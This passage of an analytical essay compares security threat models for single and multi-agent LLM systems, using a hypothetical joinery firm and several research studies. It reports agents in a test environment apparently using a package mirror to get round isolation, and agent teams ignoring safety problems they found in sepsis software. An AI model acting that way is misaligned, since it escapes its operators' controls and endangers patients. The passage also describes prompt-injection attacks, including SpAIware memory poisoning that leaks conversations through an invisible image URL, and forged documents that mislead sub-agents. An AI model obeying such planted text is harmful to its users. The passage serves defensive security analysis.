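Established security principles are easier to apply to these systems than established security mechanisms. An Android developer can list an app's permissions in advance because the app has a fixed job, but an agent's job changes with every request. Users also state limits in words such as "don't share anything sensitive", which ordinary software can't check. A language model could translate these limits into formal rules, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that nobody can yet guarantee the translation is correct. These difficulties also arise with a single agent, which suggests that much of what is new comes from using a language model rather than from using several agents.

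### Following information and authority

A third approach is to classify systems by who can influence each decision and what that decision can set in motion. Let *W*(*v*) be everyone who can influence decision *v*, as in the joinery firm's threat model, and let *A*(*v*) be the actions that *v* can trigger. The system's exposure is then

*E* = {(*w*, *a*) : *w* ∈ *W*(*v*) and *a* ∈ *A*(*v*) for some decision *v*}

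If two systems have the same *E*, the same people could cause the same harm in both, whether there is one agent or ten.

A single agent can have most of the dangerous pairs. In the SpAIware attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses, a web page or document planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose address contained the text. The attack combined memory poisoning with a leak through a web request in just one agent.

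Even without long-term memory, one step of an agent's work can corrupt the next. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this in an agent that kept every tool result in its context. On tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injection arrived in the first result, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and never in the fourth. The agent rereads an early injection at every later step, which may explain the difference, but an early injection also gives the agent more time to act on it, and the tasks weren't the same at each position.

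*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares such agents with computers that run every program in the same memory. In the agents the paper examined, all the tools shared one context. Operating systems solved the problem of shared memory by giving each running program its own memory and explicit channels to the others.

Authority also depends on who owns the agents. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) treats the boundary between organisations as the important one, because agents from different companies may have conflicting goals and no common authority. New agents can also join partway through a task, so a threat model with a fixed list of components is incomplete.

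By this standard, the joinery firm's situation changes more when it starts dealing with a merchant's sales agent than when it splits one agent into four. That seems right, but Ko and colleagues describe plausible attack scenarios but don't test them, so the size of the added risk is unclear.

*E* also leaves out how likely each pair is to lead to harm. Text may become more or less convincing as it passes through other agents, so the number of agents could matter even if *E* stays the same.

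### One agent compared with a team

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave harmful tasks to a standalone agent and to teams running on the same model. The attacker was the user, so the study did not test hostile web pages. These are the percentages of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed in some of the 13 configurations:

| Arrangement | Browser | Writing code | Desktop |
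|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator with one executor | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Orchestrator with four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Four specialists in a chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Four specialists as equals | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

Most teams did worse than the standalone agent, but no arrangement was consistently the best or worst. The desktop test had only 44 tasks, so its differences are small in absolute terms.

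In the browser test, specialists working under an orchestrator each saw only a fragment of the request, such as an instruction to click or fill in a field, while specialists working as equals could all see the whole task and refuse it. In the coding chain, a harmful request probably looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the agent that wrote the code.

Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the danger, because the browser team with four specialists completed 97.6% of harmless tasks, compared with 92.9% for the standalone agent. The danger was smaller with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, which completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks, however Hagag and colleagues divided the roles, and none of the harmful coding tasks.

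A team of agents can also cause harm without an attacker. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared one coding agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

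Both goals could not be met. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which costs at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. Builders therefore learn little about how a model will behave in a team on one task by testing it alone, or in a team on a different task.

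Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system and more likely to ignore problems they found or leave them to others. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the five models, but 4 points after controlling for whether any agent had tested the system, found the harm and tried to fix it. The evidence was weaker for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

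Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. The researchers tested only Claude models. They chose both software tasks because earlier work had found a gap there, so the gap may be smaller on other tasks.

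Neither study separates the effect of adding an agent from that of adding a weaker one. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, did this with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They asked 180 questions about a collection of files that contained a genuine record and one or more forgeries. One kind of forgery was a signed note from a supposed senior archivist, which claimed that everyone had misread the record. Another test used five forged documents together. The figures are the number of questions, out of 180, on which the forgery produced a wrong answer:

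| Test | Strong model alone | Cheaper model alone | Strong model with cheaper sub-agent | Strong model with equal sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, signed note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, signed note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Adding an equally strong agent made almost no difference. The harm came from letting a weaker model read the evidence and report on it. But the paper's title is too strong, because in the five-document test the team of agents made far fewer errors than the cheaper model did alone. The researchers also made the orchestrator delegate, and in Claude Code they removed its file tools so that it couldn't check for itself. When they instructed an orchestrator to read the record, it made no errors in 40 trials.

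In a separate simulation, models accepted the same false report in 102 of 120 trials when it came as a sub-agent's result, but in 18 of 39 when it came as a message from a peer. This supports treating these systems as a distinct class, because a threat model for a single agent doesn't account for the credibility a report gains from its sender's role.

### When separation makes a team safer

More agents can also reduce risk, if the builder uses them to keep untrusted text away from dangerous tools. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, started with 649 emails whose hidden instructions had made a single agent running GPT-5-mini send unauthorised messages. They split the work between a reader agent, which could only save a summary, and an actor agent, which could send email but saw only that summary. Two of the 649 attacks still worked, and none did when the reader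 also had to put its summary into fixed fields. With fixed fields but no second agent, 92 worked.

These results probably overstate the benefit. Cheng and Tsao selected attacks that had already beaten the single agent, and some might have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. None of the attacks had been written to survive a handover between agents. Injected content still reached 63.7% of the summaries in the full system, so an attacker who adapted to the design might still succeed.

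Wen and colleagues give each tool call to a separate worker, which can return only values in an agreed format. This isolation alone reduced attack success to 2.19% on AgentDojo, and further checks reduced it to 0.78%. The system completed 64.4% of harmless tasks, slightly more than an ordinary agent's 63.5%, perhaps because its main agent had less irrelevant text to read.

*Twin Agent* (2026) uses a looser channel, in which one agent reads untrusted content and sends short hints to a second agent that has the privileges. A detector blocks any hint that looks like an injection. The paper calls this "secure-by-design", but it is secure only if attackers cannot write a short hint that the detector misses and the privileged agent follows.

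Separation seems to help in these studies and hurt in Wang and Mannby's because the attacks differ. Keeping a web page away from the agent that sends email makes it harder for instructions on the page to reach that agent, but it also prevents the agent from noticing that a document looks forged. In another of Wang and Mannby's simulations, five models that combined other agents' reports repeated a misled worker's error in 751 of 757 trials. They made no errors when they could see the original source.

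The joinery firm faces both problems. Fixed fields can keep a request for contracts on a merchant's page from reaching the orchestrator, but the orchestrator can't tell from a number alone whether a price is false. The firm's comparison with the last invoice helps because the invoice is independent evidence and the orchestrator doesn't have to read more of the merchant's text.

### Three borderline systems

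If the firm replaced its four agents with one that had a browser, the shared drive, the notes file and email, all eight paths in its threat model would remain. Only the handover that turns the merchant's text into a request from the mail agent's own user would disappear. The firm could also no longer give each agent different rights, so a merchant who took over the single agent would gain every right at once. Classifying by the number of agents would put this system in the simpler class, although it is probably more dangerous than a team of agents with well-separated rights. Established security principles and the analysis of *E* both show the danger.

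Offline teams provide a better case for treating teams as distinct. The sepsis teams worked from data the researchers supplied and had no adversary, yet they did worse than a single agent. A map of hostile text would miss this problem, and a map of authority could reveal it only if it also recorded who was responsible for checking the finished system. The non-composition proof wouldn't apply to a team whose operator wrote every input, because it requires a tool that returns untrusted data. But an offline team can still read text from strangers, such as customers' emails.

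The only outside connection in OpenAI's test environment was a package mirror. The environment nominally held thousands of separate agents without open internet access, so counting agents would have put each run in the simplest class. Tracing paths gives a different result, because the mirror linked the runs to each other and to the internet. Lampson's rule leads to the same conclusion. That conclusion is easy to reach in hindsight, but neither method would have predicted that the agents would use the mirror this way unless the threat model listed them as possible adversaries.

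The joinery firm can therefore use the same method for one agent or four, as long as it traces each job from start to finish instead of approving agents one at a time. If it chooses four, it should add the handovers between agents to its diagram and make someone responsible for checking the final result. A threat model that assumes isolation is harder to extend, because web access invalidates the assumption the rest of the model depends on.
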